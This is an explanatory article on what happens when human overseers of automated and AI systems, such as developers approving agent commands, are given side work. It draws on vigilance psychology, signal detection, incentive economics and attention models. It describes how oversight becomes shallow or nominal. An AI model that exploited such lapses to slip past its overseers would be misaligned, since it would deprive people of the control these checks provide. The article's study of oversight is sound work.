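# Giving human overseers other work to do: what happens to oversight

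## What it means to give an overseer other work

The human overseer of an automated system is the person whose job is to notice when the system goes wrong and to stop or correct it. Because the system usually works correctly, the overseer can look idle, and organisations often assign that person other work during the same hours. Psychologists have studied attention in such jobs since the 1940s, first in radar operators and later in pilots, plant operators and drivers. The subject has returned with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf and occasionally pause for a human decision.

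A developer is writing the payment page of a program while an AI agent reworks the database code in another window. Every few minutes the agent stops and asks for permission to run a command. The developer switches windows, reads all or most of the command, approves it and goes back to the payment page. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use such agents, treats this kind of request as a typical part of the work, and 57% of its respondents said that they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), answering such a request properly means judging what the command will do and whether it fits the task that the developer handed over. Both judgements require the developer to stop thinking about the payment page for a while.

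### Four ways to load an overseer

The developer is a loaded overseer, meaning one with side work, which is any productive task that falls in the same hours as the oversight. Organisations load people in four ways:

- They add a second task. The attendant who watches a row of packing robots also answers customers' emails.
- They merge two posts into one. A test car that used to carry one person to watch the road and another to log data now carries one person for both, a change Uber had made before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.
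- They give one person more systems to watch. A remote operator who supervised one driverless taxi now supervises ten, and from the point of view of any one taxi the other nine are side work.
- They make the person who needs the output its safety check as well. A manager with a vacancy to fill also checks the hiring software for unfairness.

If an employer takes the emails away from the attendant, the attendant still has the job of watching robots. The hiring manager, however, was already there to hire people, and oversight was added to that job later. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that arrangement in principle. They treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill, as a radiologist does when working with a diagnostic tool and overriding its wrong readings. But they also hold that oversight has to be deliberate, which means someone must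 assign the role and train the person for it. Many developers who click through approval prompts have presumably been neither assigned the role nor trained for it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are warier of the double role, for reasons discussed below. They also point out that an overseer may take on extra duties, such as making engineering decisions, but that those duties are not oversight just because an overseer performs them.

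### Monitoring and review

Monitoring means watching a running system for rare failures that may come without any alarm, as a safety driver does. Review means judging items such as proposed commands, code changes or factual claims one at a time. An editor checking a machine translation is doing review. Side work harms both monitoring and review, but in different ways.

A monitored system can fail while its overseer is looking away. A safety driver who looks down at a tablet for four seconds sees nothing on the road during that time. Side work therefore harms monitoring by making the overseer look too late or not at all. An item for review, by contrast, usually waits. An agent that has asked a developer for permission to run a command does nothing until the developer answers, so the developer nearly always looks at the request. But the developer wants to get back to a half-written function,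 and every extra minute spent on the command takes time from that work, so the likely harm is a shallow review.

The two kinds of oversight can also turn into each other. A developer who tires of the prompts and switches on automatic approval no longer reviews the agent's actions, and can catch a bad one only by monitoring.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched agents in real time. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked. They focused on reviewing finished code, though one described their understanding of code they had not written as "very surface level". Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review the whole change again, since the fix might have affected other places. The researchers suspect that monitoring was rare because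 these developers gave agents small, quick tasks. That is plausible, but 12 of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, and developers elsewhere may divide their tasks differently.

### What real control requires

Sterz and colleagues propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. The person must have causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The person must also have epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation and about what would help. The third condition is self-control, which means the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, and is in a position to keep paying attention. The fourth is fitting intentions, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce the risk. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the system.

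When an overseer has other work, it is useful to divide what oversight requires into noticing, understanding, time, power and willingness, because the other work reduces only some of these.

Noticing problems is the part of oversight that can lapse least visibly. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The overseer is still at the post, but the oversight has stopped. This person has too little to do, so taking away all other work is not always the remedy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses that overseers need a stimulating task, though answering customers' emails may not be the right kind of stimulation.

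Someone can notice a fault and still not know what it means. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that industrial plant operators keep predictions and decisions about the process in mind, rather than raw readings. These take time to build up, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer who is working on a spreadsheet when an alarm sounds has not had that time to prepare.

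An overseer's time budget runs from the first sign of a failure to the last moment at which acting still helps. Suppose it is ten seconds, and working out what has happened takes five. A dedicated overseer, who has no other work, then has five seconds left to act, while a loaded overseer who needs three seconds to turn back from other work has two. For some systems, the budget is too short for anyone. Bainbridge thought that failures developing within a few seconds called for a reliable automatic response, and that if none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the everyday example of a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for real-time human oversight.

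Side work affects an overseer's power to act less than it affects the other conditions for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace where what the overseer does is ignored by default. Manheim and Homewood describe automated processes in which a human is there to tick a box and the system has no way to act on that person's judgement. Taking away such an overseer's other tasks would not give them any more power to act.

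Overseers are least willing to intervene when they need the output. In Sterz and colleagues' hiring case, a manager may be able to correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting candidates who look weaker on paper. The manager's duty as overseer then conflicts with the duty to interview the best candidates. The developer with the agent faces a milder version of this conflict, because refusing a command delays the developer's own feature. Gaube and colleagues add that an employer can make this worse with productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

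If one of these conditions fails and the post stays filled, oversight is only nominal, meaning that the post exists on paper but the overseer rarely changes what the system does when it errs. Gaube and colleagues warn that the overseer may then become a scapegoat. The account by Sterz and colleagues shows why that would be wrong. In their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible, so a worker whose assigned duties made noticing an error impossible was not responsible for missing it.

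### How attention fails, with and without side work

Overseers with no other work miss things too. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how, in 1943, Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. He sat people in front of a clock-like dial and asked them to report when the pointer made an occasional double step. After the first half hour they reliably caught fewer. This decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a watch is called the vigilance decrement. Reviewing the research since then in *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could shrink or remove the decrement in Mackworth's experiments, and that urging people to pay attention did nothing. Bainbridge concluded from work of this kind that monitoring for unlikely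 faults is "humanly impossible" and should be left to automatic alarms, though that leaves open who would notice a broken alarm. "Humanly impossible" seems too strong, because detections in these studies declined but did not stop. Still, the decline means that removing an overseer's other work cannot guarantee good monitoring.

Automation complacency means checking a machine less often than its real failure rate warrants. Checking less often is sensible when the machine almost never fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Mackworth's watchers became less attentive even though they had nothing else to do. An employer who assigns side work to relieve boredom may therefore be replacing that problem with complacency,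 and experiments are needed to determine which does more harm.

Automation bias occurs when a person treats a particular output from the system as a substitute for looking at the evidence. Sterz and colleagues mention a judge who sees a high computer-generated risk score and then gives more weight to whatever in the file agrees with it. Automation bias is a danger mainly in review. If an agent supplies a fluent explanation with every command, a hurried developer may read the explanation and skip the command.

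The out-of-the-loop problem affects people who have lost track of what the automation is doing. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an operator who may be slow to detect a failure, decide whether to intervene and find the right action, or may fail to do these things at all. Bainbridge had already given two of the reasons: skills fade when nobody uses them, and a person who is not running the process has no current picture of it. She also concluded, in a point that bears directly on side work, that a human who has to take over needs to be more skilled than average and *less* loaded, because something is probably already wrong by then.

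Overseers' minds also wander when they have no other work. Gouraud and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots with nothing to do at the controls thought more about unrelated matters the more the automation did for them. They also report estimates that people's minds wander between 24% and 60% of the time across various activities.

### Measuring an overseer

The most direct measure is the catch rate, the share of the system's real errors that the overseer notices and stops. It can mislead on its own, because an overseer who stops the system every minute will catch nearly every error but make the system useless. So it has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, which is how often the overseer intervenes when nothing is wrong.

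Psychologists combine the two by means of signal detection theory, which Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain for studies of vigilance. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell errors from normal behaviour) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before speaking up). With H for the catch rate, F for the false alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, the usual formulas are:

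d′ = z(H) − z(F)  (sensitivity)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]  (criterion; higher means more cautious)

An overseer who catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal events has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. If the catch rate drops to 60% and false alarms drop to 1.3%, d′ is still about 2.5. The overseer can still tell errors from normal events as well as before, and has only become more reluctant to report an error. If the catch rate drops to 60% but false alarms stay at 5%, d′ falls to 1.9, and the overseer has become worse at telling them apart.

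If the original overseer is given side work that takes their eyes off the system for half of all events, and nothing else changes, the catch rate falls to 40% and the false alarm rate to 2.5%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 1.1, as if the person had become both less perceptive and more cautious, when in fact they were just not looking half the time. Klein and Feltmate warn about this confusion. It matters because the remedies differ, and training in what faults look like does little for an overseer who is reading email when they occur. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that in many watching tasks false alarms are so rare to begin with that a more cautious observer and a less sensitive one produce the same data.

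Response time matters because even a correct intervention doesn't help if it comes after the time budget has run out. Response time may also show how alert someone is. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a dial while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. On average, they were best at catching the dial's signals and avoiding false reports when they responded quickly to the light.

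Organisations tend to count approvals given and hours on duty, but neither number measures oversight. If 2 in every 100 of an agent's requests are harmful, a developer who catches every harmful request approves 98%, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A manager would hardly notice the difference. Requiring approval does not guarantee close review either, since 64% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said that they often approve at least one type of action without it. Hours on duty do not show whether someone was paying attention. Bainbridge remarked that making operators keep a log is a classic way of forcing them to pay attention, but that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

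Measuring the catch rate requires knowing how many errors there were. Experimenters know because they plant the errors themselves. An employer mostly learns of errors that someone caught or that did visible harm.

An oversight post can be staffed in three ways: with an overseer who has other work, with a dedicated overseer (who also gets tired and loses focus), or with no overseer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 100 dangerous errors a year, of which a dedicated overseer would stop 70 and one with other work would stop 50. The other work then lets 20 more errors through, but the overseer still stops 50 that nobody would otherwise catch. If the overseer with other work would stop only 5, it is less clear that having one is better than having none, because human overseers also introduce mistakes and biases of their own, as Gaube and colleagues point out, and these must be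 weighed against the 5 errors stopped. A company with an overseer may also believe it can do without the automatic stops or limits on the system that it would have reason to add if it knew nobody was watching.

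## Economic theory: why the overseer's post is asked to pay for itself

A firm pays a dedicated overseer for every hour of work, and its accounts show the wage but not the failures the overseer prevents. After a successful intervention, the manager sees only a halted machine and an employee who believes it was about to do damage. On most days the overseer doesn't intervene, and an excellent overseer looks the same as a useless one, so the manager has little evidence to justify the wage.

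### A break-even example

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours on average and each failure costs the firm 50,000 dollars. (All numbers in this example are invented.) With nobody watching, the firm would lose an average of 50 dollars an hour. A dedicated overseer who catches 80% of failures cuts that loss to 10 dollars an hour. An overseer who also does other work catches only 50%, which leaves a loss of 25 dollars an hour, but the other work earns the firm 25 dollars an hour. Adding the other work therefore raises the expected loss by 15 dollars an hour and earns 25, so the firm gains 10 dollars an hour. The overseer's wage doesn't affect the comparison, because the firm pays it either way.

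Now suppose that each failure also does 50,000 dollars of damage to people outside the firm, who get no compensation. The extra loss from loading is then 30 dollars an hour, which is more than the side work earns. The firm still gains 10 dollars an hour, but everyone together is 5 dollars an hour worse off.

In general, loading pays when

v > λ × L × (h_D − h_L)

where v is the hourly value of the side work, λ is the number of failures per hour, L is the loss per failure, and h_D and h_L are the catch rates of the dedicated and the loaded overseer. With the numbers above, the firm gains from loading whenever failures are rarer than one in 600 hours. Once outsiders' losses count, loading is worthwhile only when failures are rarer than one in 1,200 hours. Between those two rates the firm has a reason to load its overseer and everyone else has a reason to object.

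If failures become ten times rarer, the extra loss from giving the overseer other work drops to 1.50 dollars an hour for the firm, or 3 dollars with outsiders included, and the arrangement pays by either measure. A dedicated overseer becomes hard to justify, because that person now prevents 4 dollars of loss an hour, or 8 dollars with outsiders included, which is less than almost any wage. The realistic choice is then between an overseer with other work and no overseer, and the firm will keep the post only if it pays for itself in some other way.

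This assumes that the remaining failures are no worse than the old ones. If engineers remove the small, common faults first, the remaining failures may be ten times rarer but ten times as damaging, so the total damage would be unchanged.

The manager would not learn much from experience either. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the original system fails about twice, and the loaded overseer misses one of those failures on average. But if failures come at random, about 37% of loaded overseers would miss none that year. If failures were ten times rarer, about 90% would miss none. The side work brings in 50,000 dollars over the same year.

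### Paying for output when nobody can measure care

The example treats catch rates as fixed, but overseers partly determine them by choosing what to attend to. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when only some can be measured. One of its illustrations is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

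For an overseer, let t₁ be the effort that goes into side work and t₂ the effort that goes into watching. The overseer bears a private cost C(t₁, t₂), and the employer receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The employer cannot observe watching at all, and sees only a noisy measure of the side work, x = t₁ + ε. Pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus rate. The overseer chooses both efforts to get the most pay for the least cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if the overseer does some of each task, the best bonus rate for the two parties jointly is

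α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The subscripts stand for derivatives, so B₁ is the value of a little more side work and B₂ the value of a little more watching. C₁₂ is positive when doing more of one task makes the other harder. C₁₂/C₂₂ is then how much watching the overseer gives up for each extra unit of side work. The numerator is the value of more side work minus the value of the watching it displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus further when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the overseer dislikes risk (r).

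If the averages in the break-even example also hold at the margin, the top line is 25 − 15 = 10 dollars, and a modest bonus for side work makes sense. With outsiders' losses included, it is 25 − 30 = −5 dollars. The best bonus is then negative, so the employer should discourage output even though it is valuable.

The result is more extreme if the overseer divides one supply of attention between the two tasks and a minute on either takes the same effort. The overseer then spends each minute on whichever task pays more. Watching earns nothing extra, so any bonus for side work, however small, draws all attention away from watching. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the employer should then pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks, which is true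 of many employees. It also assumes that the whole job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. That assumption fits a test car on a public road better than a row of packing robots, which would pack boxes correctly for most of the day with nobody watching.

An hourly target can have the same effect as a bonus. Suppose the attendant who watches those robots must also answer twelve customer emails an hour, and the supervisor gets a daily count of the emails. It is then safer for the attendant to neglect the robots than the emails, and an instruction to watch the robots carefully does little to change that.

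An employer who cannot reward care directly can remove the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder it is to measure the main job, the more side activities an employer should forbid. The employer should allow an activity if it yields more, in the time the worker would actually spend on it, than the same time would have yielded in the main job. An employer may therefore be right to ban one activity and allow another that is less valuable at every level of effort, because workers would spend too long on the first. By this reasoning, an absorbing programming project may be a worse side task for an overseer than dull paperwork that produces less. Their model covers private activities, such as personal telephone calls, so applying the result to work that the employer assigns is an extension.

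They also consider splitting the tasks between two people of identical ability. In the best arrangement, one person gets the easy-to-measure tasks, strong bonuses and a heavier load, while the other gets the hard-to-measure tasks, weaker bonuses and less strenuous work. The second job sounds much like the idle-looking post that a cost-conscious manager wants to fill with other work.

This conclusion might not hold in two cases. First, the employer could spend money on measuring care. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) shows that spending on assessing a task should rise with the worker's tendency to shirk it. Second, the side work might make watching easier, for instance by keeping a bored person awake. C₁₂ would then be negative, and the formula would give a larger bonus for side work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on banning and separating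 tasks don't cover this second case, because they treat all attention as interchangeable. Experiments are needed to determine whether C₁₂ is positive or negative for a given post.

### Why care costs more as the AI errs less

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that better AI makes this problem worse. They call it the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, a careful reviewer spends nearly all their time confirming correct work, and a careless one usually gets the same result. *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, quotes Cachon as saying that the pay needed to keep a reviewer careful "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

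The mathematics is short. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider an AI that gives a wrong answer with probability p. A reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e), and corrects a wrong answer with probability q(e). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so it is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose the employer pays R for every right answer. A reviewer who does nothing already earns R(1 − p) on average. Effort adds only R · p · q(e), so the reviewer works up to the point where

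R · p · q′(e) = c′(e)

If p halves, R has to double to produce the same effort. In the simplest version, with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, an effort of 0.8 requires a payment of 8 units per right answer when the AI errs 10% of the time, 80 units when it errs 1% of the time, and 800 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Meanwhile, the effort is worth less to the employer because there are fewer errors to catch.

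Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p under any scheme that is linear in the number of right answers. They also prove that no scheme based on accuracy alone, including random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, avoids the problem. They call this problem incentive collapse.

The general proof is weaker than the name suggests. For pay schemes of any shape, and a reviewer who does not mind risk, the lower limit on pay grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. The logarithm triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, whereas 1/p grows a hundredfold. The result also holds only if pay is never negative. An employer who could fine reviewers 800 units for each wrong answer would get the same effort at the 0.1% error rate, and the fines would average only 0.16 units per answer. But few employees could pay an 800-unit fine, and even fewer would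 accept a job that carried one.

Yin and colleagues do not model side work, but their model can easily be extended to include it. Suppose the reviewer loses 0.4 units in bonuses elsewhere for each unit of effort spent checking. At an error rate of 1%, the payment for a right answer then has to rise from 80 to 120. Offsetting a small reward for side work takes a very large reward for accuracy, because the reviewer is paid for side work every time but almost never for checking.

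They propose that the employer plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If a share ρ of tasks carries a planted error and each catch earns a bonus b, a reviewer who does not mind risk chooses effort so that ρ · b · q′(e) = c′(e), and p drops out. With planted errors in 5% of tasks, a bonus of 16 units leads the reviewer to choose an effort of 0.8, at an average cost of 0.64 units per task, however good the AI is. This works only if reviewers cannot recognise the planted errors without checking the answer.

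Without something like this, firms may hold back from advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept the occasional failure, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. The summary doesn't list giving overseers other work, which seems to be a less visible way of relying on the AI entirely, since someone still occupies the post.

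### What checking costs, and who decides to do it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. Their formula for the cost of verifying a task is

c_H = w × t_fb / S

Here w is what the expert's time could earn elsewhere, t_fb is the delay before the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's stock of experience. The delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. It counts as a cost because the person who approved the work is answerable for it until the outcome is known.

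A firm will pay to have a task checked only if the cost of checking it, c_H, is below the firm's verification budget B, the most it would spend on checking that task. Tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more than B to check fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone". For such tasks, it is rational for the firm to deploy the AI unchecked, since it keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk.

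Side work enters this formula through w. If an engineer's own project brings in 200 dollars an hour, an hour of checking means giving up that income. If AI makes the project more productive, checking becomes more expensive even though it takes no longer. The formula is best read as a list of what raises or lowers the cost. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate B or S for any occupation, and it is not obvious how to measure a stock of experience in units that can be compared with a budget.

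In many workplaces, the worker rather than the firm decides how much checking happens. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model that choice in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The worker and the institution both weigh success against effort, but they weigh them differently, since a failure usually harms a hospital or a bank more than it harms the employee who let it through.

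The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. If the AI goes from being right 65% of the time to 95%, that benefit shrinks to a seventh, and a worker has to find errors seven times as quickly for any checking to be worthwhile. Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour can change abruptly. In their model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight improvement in the AI can move a worker from one to the other. Even diligent workers who understand the AI perfectly well may therefore check less than their employer would like.

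Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, give a more favourable account of spreading attention thinly. In their model, a worker with limited capacity must choose between taking more care over each project and finishing more projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it accurately should put less effort into each project and take on more of them, and total output rises. A worker who overrates the AI withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI leads to worse results overall. A worker who underrates the AI still gains from improvements, but more slowly. Qi and Wang suggest correcting workers' beliefs or charging them part of the cost of running the AI, so that they take on fewer projects and put more effort into each.

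*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reaches a related result without assuming any misjudgement. In its model, more AI assistance can lower productivity when people's skills or the AI's unreliability depend on how people use the AI.

### When side work is efficient

In these models, side work is efficient when it earns more than the full cost of the failures it lets through. This can happen when failures are rare or do little damage, or when a dedicated overseer would miss nearly as many through boredom. In the break-even example, the firm gains from side work unless the catch rate falls by more than 50 percentage points. Including outsiders' losses lowers that limit to 25 points.

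If an AI is reliably good at some tasks and reliably poor at others, the overseer knows when to look and can do something else the rest of the time. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found experimentally that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing. A reviewer under this policy has fewer cases to check and could do other work in the time saved. But the gain depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors, since a confident mistake would go through unchecked.

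Some side work may even keep the overseer competent. In Catalini and colleagues' model, experience grows through hands-on work and practice and otherwise decays, so automating routine tasks gradually destroys the ability to check them. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calculates what share of cases professionals would have to work through themselves, rather than merely approve, to keep their skill constant. The formula is

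h_min = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, γ is the rate at which skill fades and φ is the rate at which people learn from failures. The required share rises as the AI gets better, because failures are the only occasions for learning in this model. Bauer puts it at 75% for software development, with an assumed failure rate of 30%, and at 92% for radiology, with a rate of 10%. Those figures seem too high to take literally, since people surely learn something from cases in which the AI is right. Still, the argument does suggest that a radiologist who reads some scans without the AI is doing more useful side work than one who answers emails.

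Some evidence suggests that such skills fade. Bauer cites a study in which endoscopists' detection of precancerous growths, in examinations done without AI, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had been using AI. Other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused the decline.

### What liability and insurance change

If the law made the firm in the break-even example pay for outsiders' losses, loading would cost it 30 dollars an hour instead of 15, so it would keep its overseer dedicated. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, liability raises the verification budget B and so moves some tasks out of the runaway risk zone. It would change the decision only for firms whose systems fail between once in 600 hours and once in 1,200 hours. Firms with more frequent failures already have enough reason to avoid loading, and those with less frequent failures would load anyway.

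Liability is also weaker in practice because victims have to prove fault. If outsiders succeed only half the time, a failure costs the firm 75,000 dollars on average. The extra loss from loading is then 22.50 dollars an hour, so loading is profitable again. Damages would have to be twice the actual harm to offset this. Bauer points out that in contracts between a firm and its client, common-law courts may strike down such a multiple as a penalty. Bauer suggests that the firm can then make fault easier to prove by keeping logs and audit trails. In some fields the professional does not bear the liability. In German child protection, for example, the state assumes it.

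Insurance can undo the effect of liability. If the firm is insured for all losses above a deductible of 10,000 dollars per failure, and pays the same premium however it staffs the post, giving the overseer side work costs it only 3 dollars an hour instead of 30. Holmstrom and Milgrom recall a comparison with homeowners, who have too little reason to prevent fires once they are insured. An insurer who knew about the side work could restore the full 30 dollars by charging 27 dollars an hour more for it, but would need to know both catch rates to set that price.

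A firm that bears the full cost of any harm still has to get its overseer to watch. Liability gives the firm a reason to pay for that attention, but an overseer who earns bonuses for emails still faces the same choice between watching and working on emails.

### Untested assumptions

All of these models assume that overseers weigh pay against effort. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be right, though nurses and pilots do a good deal of checking for no extra pay. The evidence from Agarwal and colleagues is mixed. People in their experiment cut their effort when the AI was confident, as the theory predicts. But unlike reviewers who simply free-ride on the AI, they also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

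Data on losses are also limited. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, says the calibration in *The Institutional Window* illustrates the possible cases and does not estimate the effects of any law.

The most important unknown for an employer is how much the catch rate differs between a dedicated overseer and one with other work, and measuring this on the job is slow. Telling a rate of 80% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 40 failures under each arrangement. At one failure in 1,000 hours, a single post would need 20 working years under each arrangement, and someone would have to learn of every failure the overseer missed.

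## Models of divided attention: how often a busy overseer looks and how long an alarm waits

Employers can estimate how side work affects an overseer without waiting 20 years for data on missed failures, because psychologists and engineers have modelled how people divide their attention. Some models explain why two tasks interfere with each other. Others predict how often a busy person looks at a machine or how long an alarm goes unanswered.

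### Why two tasks interfere

In a standard laboratory task, a person hears a tone and presses one key if it is low and another if it is high. A moment later, a second signal requires a different response. The second response is delayed, and the delay is longer when the gap between the signals is shorter. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* describes Harold Pashler's explanation, known as the central bottleneck, which is that people can mostly perceive two things or make two movements at once, but they choose responses one at a time.

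Suppose hearing the tone takes 0.1 seconds and choosing the key takes another 0.3. If the second signal comes 0.05 seconds after the tone and also takes 0.1 seconds to perceive, the person is ready to choose a response to it at 0.15 seconds but cannot start until the first choice is finished at 0.4. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, even pressing a button can delay a second response by half a second or more, which adds about 7 metres to a car's braking distance at 30 miles an hour. On this account, the worst side work is the kind that requires many decisions, whichever senses it uses, so a safety driver who is choosing an answer to a question over a headset will brake late even while watching the road.

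Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several pools of attention, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pools. *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance* explains that his model sorts tasks by stage (perceiving and thinking, or choosing and making a response), by sense (sight or hearing), by type of vision (focal or ambient) and by code (spatial or verbal). Reading a text should therefore impair driving more than listening to one. By the same reasoning, the attendant who watches packing robots would do better to take customers' calls than to answer their emails.

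The two accounts disagree about how much the calls would help. If there is a bottleneck, then once the attendant has seen a jammed robot, a caller's hard question delays the response about as much as a hard email would. But the attendant is more likely to see the jam during a call, because calls leave the eyes free.

A third account concerns the time it takes to switch back after an interruption. In *Fan-out*, a study of people directing several robots at once, Olsen and Wood count the time an operator needs to recall a robot's goals and problems as part of the time that robot takes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call this cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it because their software recorded when an operator clicked on an aircraft but not when the operator had worked out what it was doing. On this account,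 the worst side work is the kind that fills the overseer's mind, such as a half-written function, and frequent switching makes the problem worse.

Which of these delays matters depends on how much time the overseer has to respond. Losing half a second is serious for a safety driver. It is negligible for an operator who has ten minutes to deal with an overheating tank, but taking five minutes to remember how the cooling system works is serious. The safety driver should avoid other work that requires quick decisions or takes their eyes off the road, while the tank operator should mainly avoid work that is hard to switch away from.

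### How often an overseer should look

In the 1950s and 1960s, John Senders sat people in front of four or six dials whose pointers moved unpredictably, some faster than others, and asked them to press a button whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders’s Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*, explain how he predicted where they would look. He borrowed a theorem from communications engineering: to reconstruct a signal from separate readings, one must take readings at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. If W is that frequency (the signal's bandwidth) and D is the length of a look, the dial takes up a share of the observer's time equal to

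T = 2 × W × D

Reading a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 cycles a second takes about 29% of the observer's time if each look lasts 0.3 seconds. The observer can take on another dial or any other task only if all the shares of time add up to no more than 100%.

This limit is optimistic. One of Senders's panels had six dials with bandwidths totalling 1.2 cycles a second. If each look lasted 0.3 seconds, monitoring them would take 72% of the observer's time, which would leave some time for other work. But when researchers repeated the experiment with 86 people and modern eye trackers, the average look lasted between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. At half a second a look, the six dials would take 120% of the observer's time. The participants looked at the fastest dial about once every two seconds, half as often as the theorem requires.

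Senders thought that people actually vary how long they wait between looks. He imagined someone reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. The reader wants to get through as many pages as possible without letting the infant fall in, and will look up sooner if the infant was close to the edge or moving towards it at the last look, or is a lively crawler. This is a sensible strategy for a busy overseer, but it works only if danger approaches visibly. An AI agent may delete the wrong folder without doing anything unusual first.

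People also notice movement out of the corner of the eye. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) hid every dial except the one participants were looking at. They caught 31% of the crossings, compared with 47% when they could see the whole panel. Some of the drop may reflect greater caution, since they also gave fewer false alarms. An overseer whose side work is in another room also gets no help from peripheral vision.

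When an overseer has other work to do, each look takes time away from it. Sheridan (1970), in *On how often the supervisor should sample*, gave a procedure for choosing the interval between looks that brings the greatest payoff, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each look using the best information available. The procedure involves calculating, before a look, how much that look is likely to improve the next decision.

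A simpler case shows the trade-off. Let each look cost c dollars of side work, let failures start λ times an hour, and let each failure cost k dollars for every hour that it goes unnoticed. An overseer who looks every T hours finds a failure T/2 hours after it starts, on average. The hourly cost of looking and of late discovery together is then

c/T + λkT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/λk). If a look costs 10 cents, failures start once in 1,000 hours and an unnoticed failure costs 60,000 dollars an hour, the overseer should look about every three and a half minutes. If failures are a hundred times rarer, the best interval is ten times longer, or about 35 minutes. An overseer of the more reliable system who looks every half hour is therefore not complacent, though a manager might think so.

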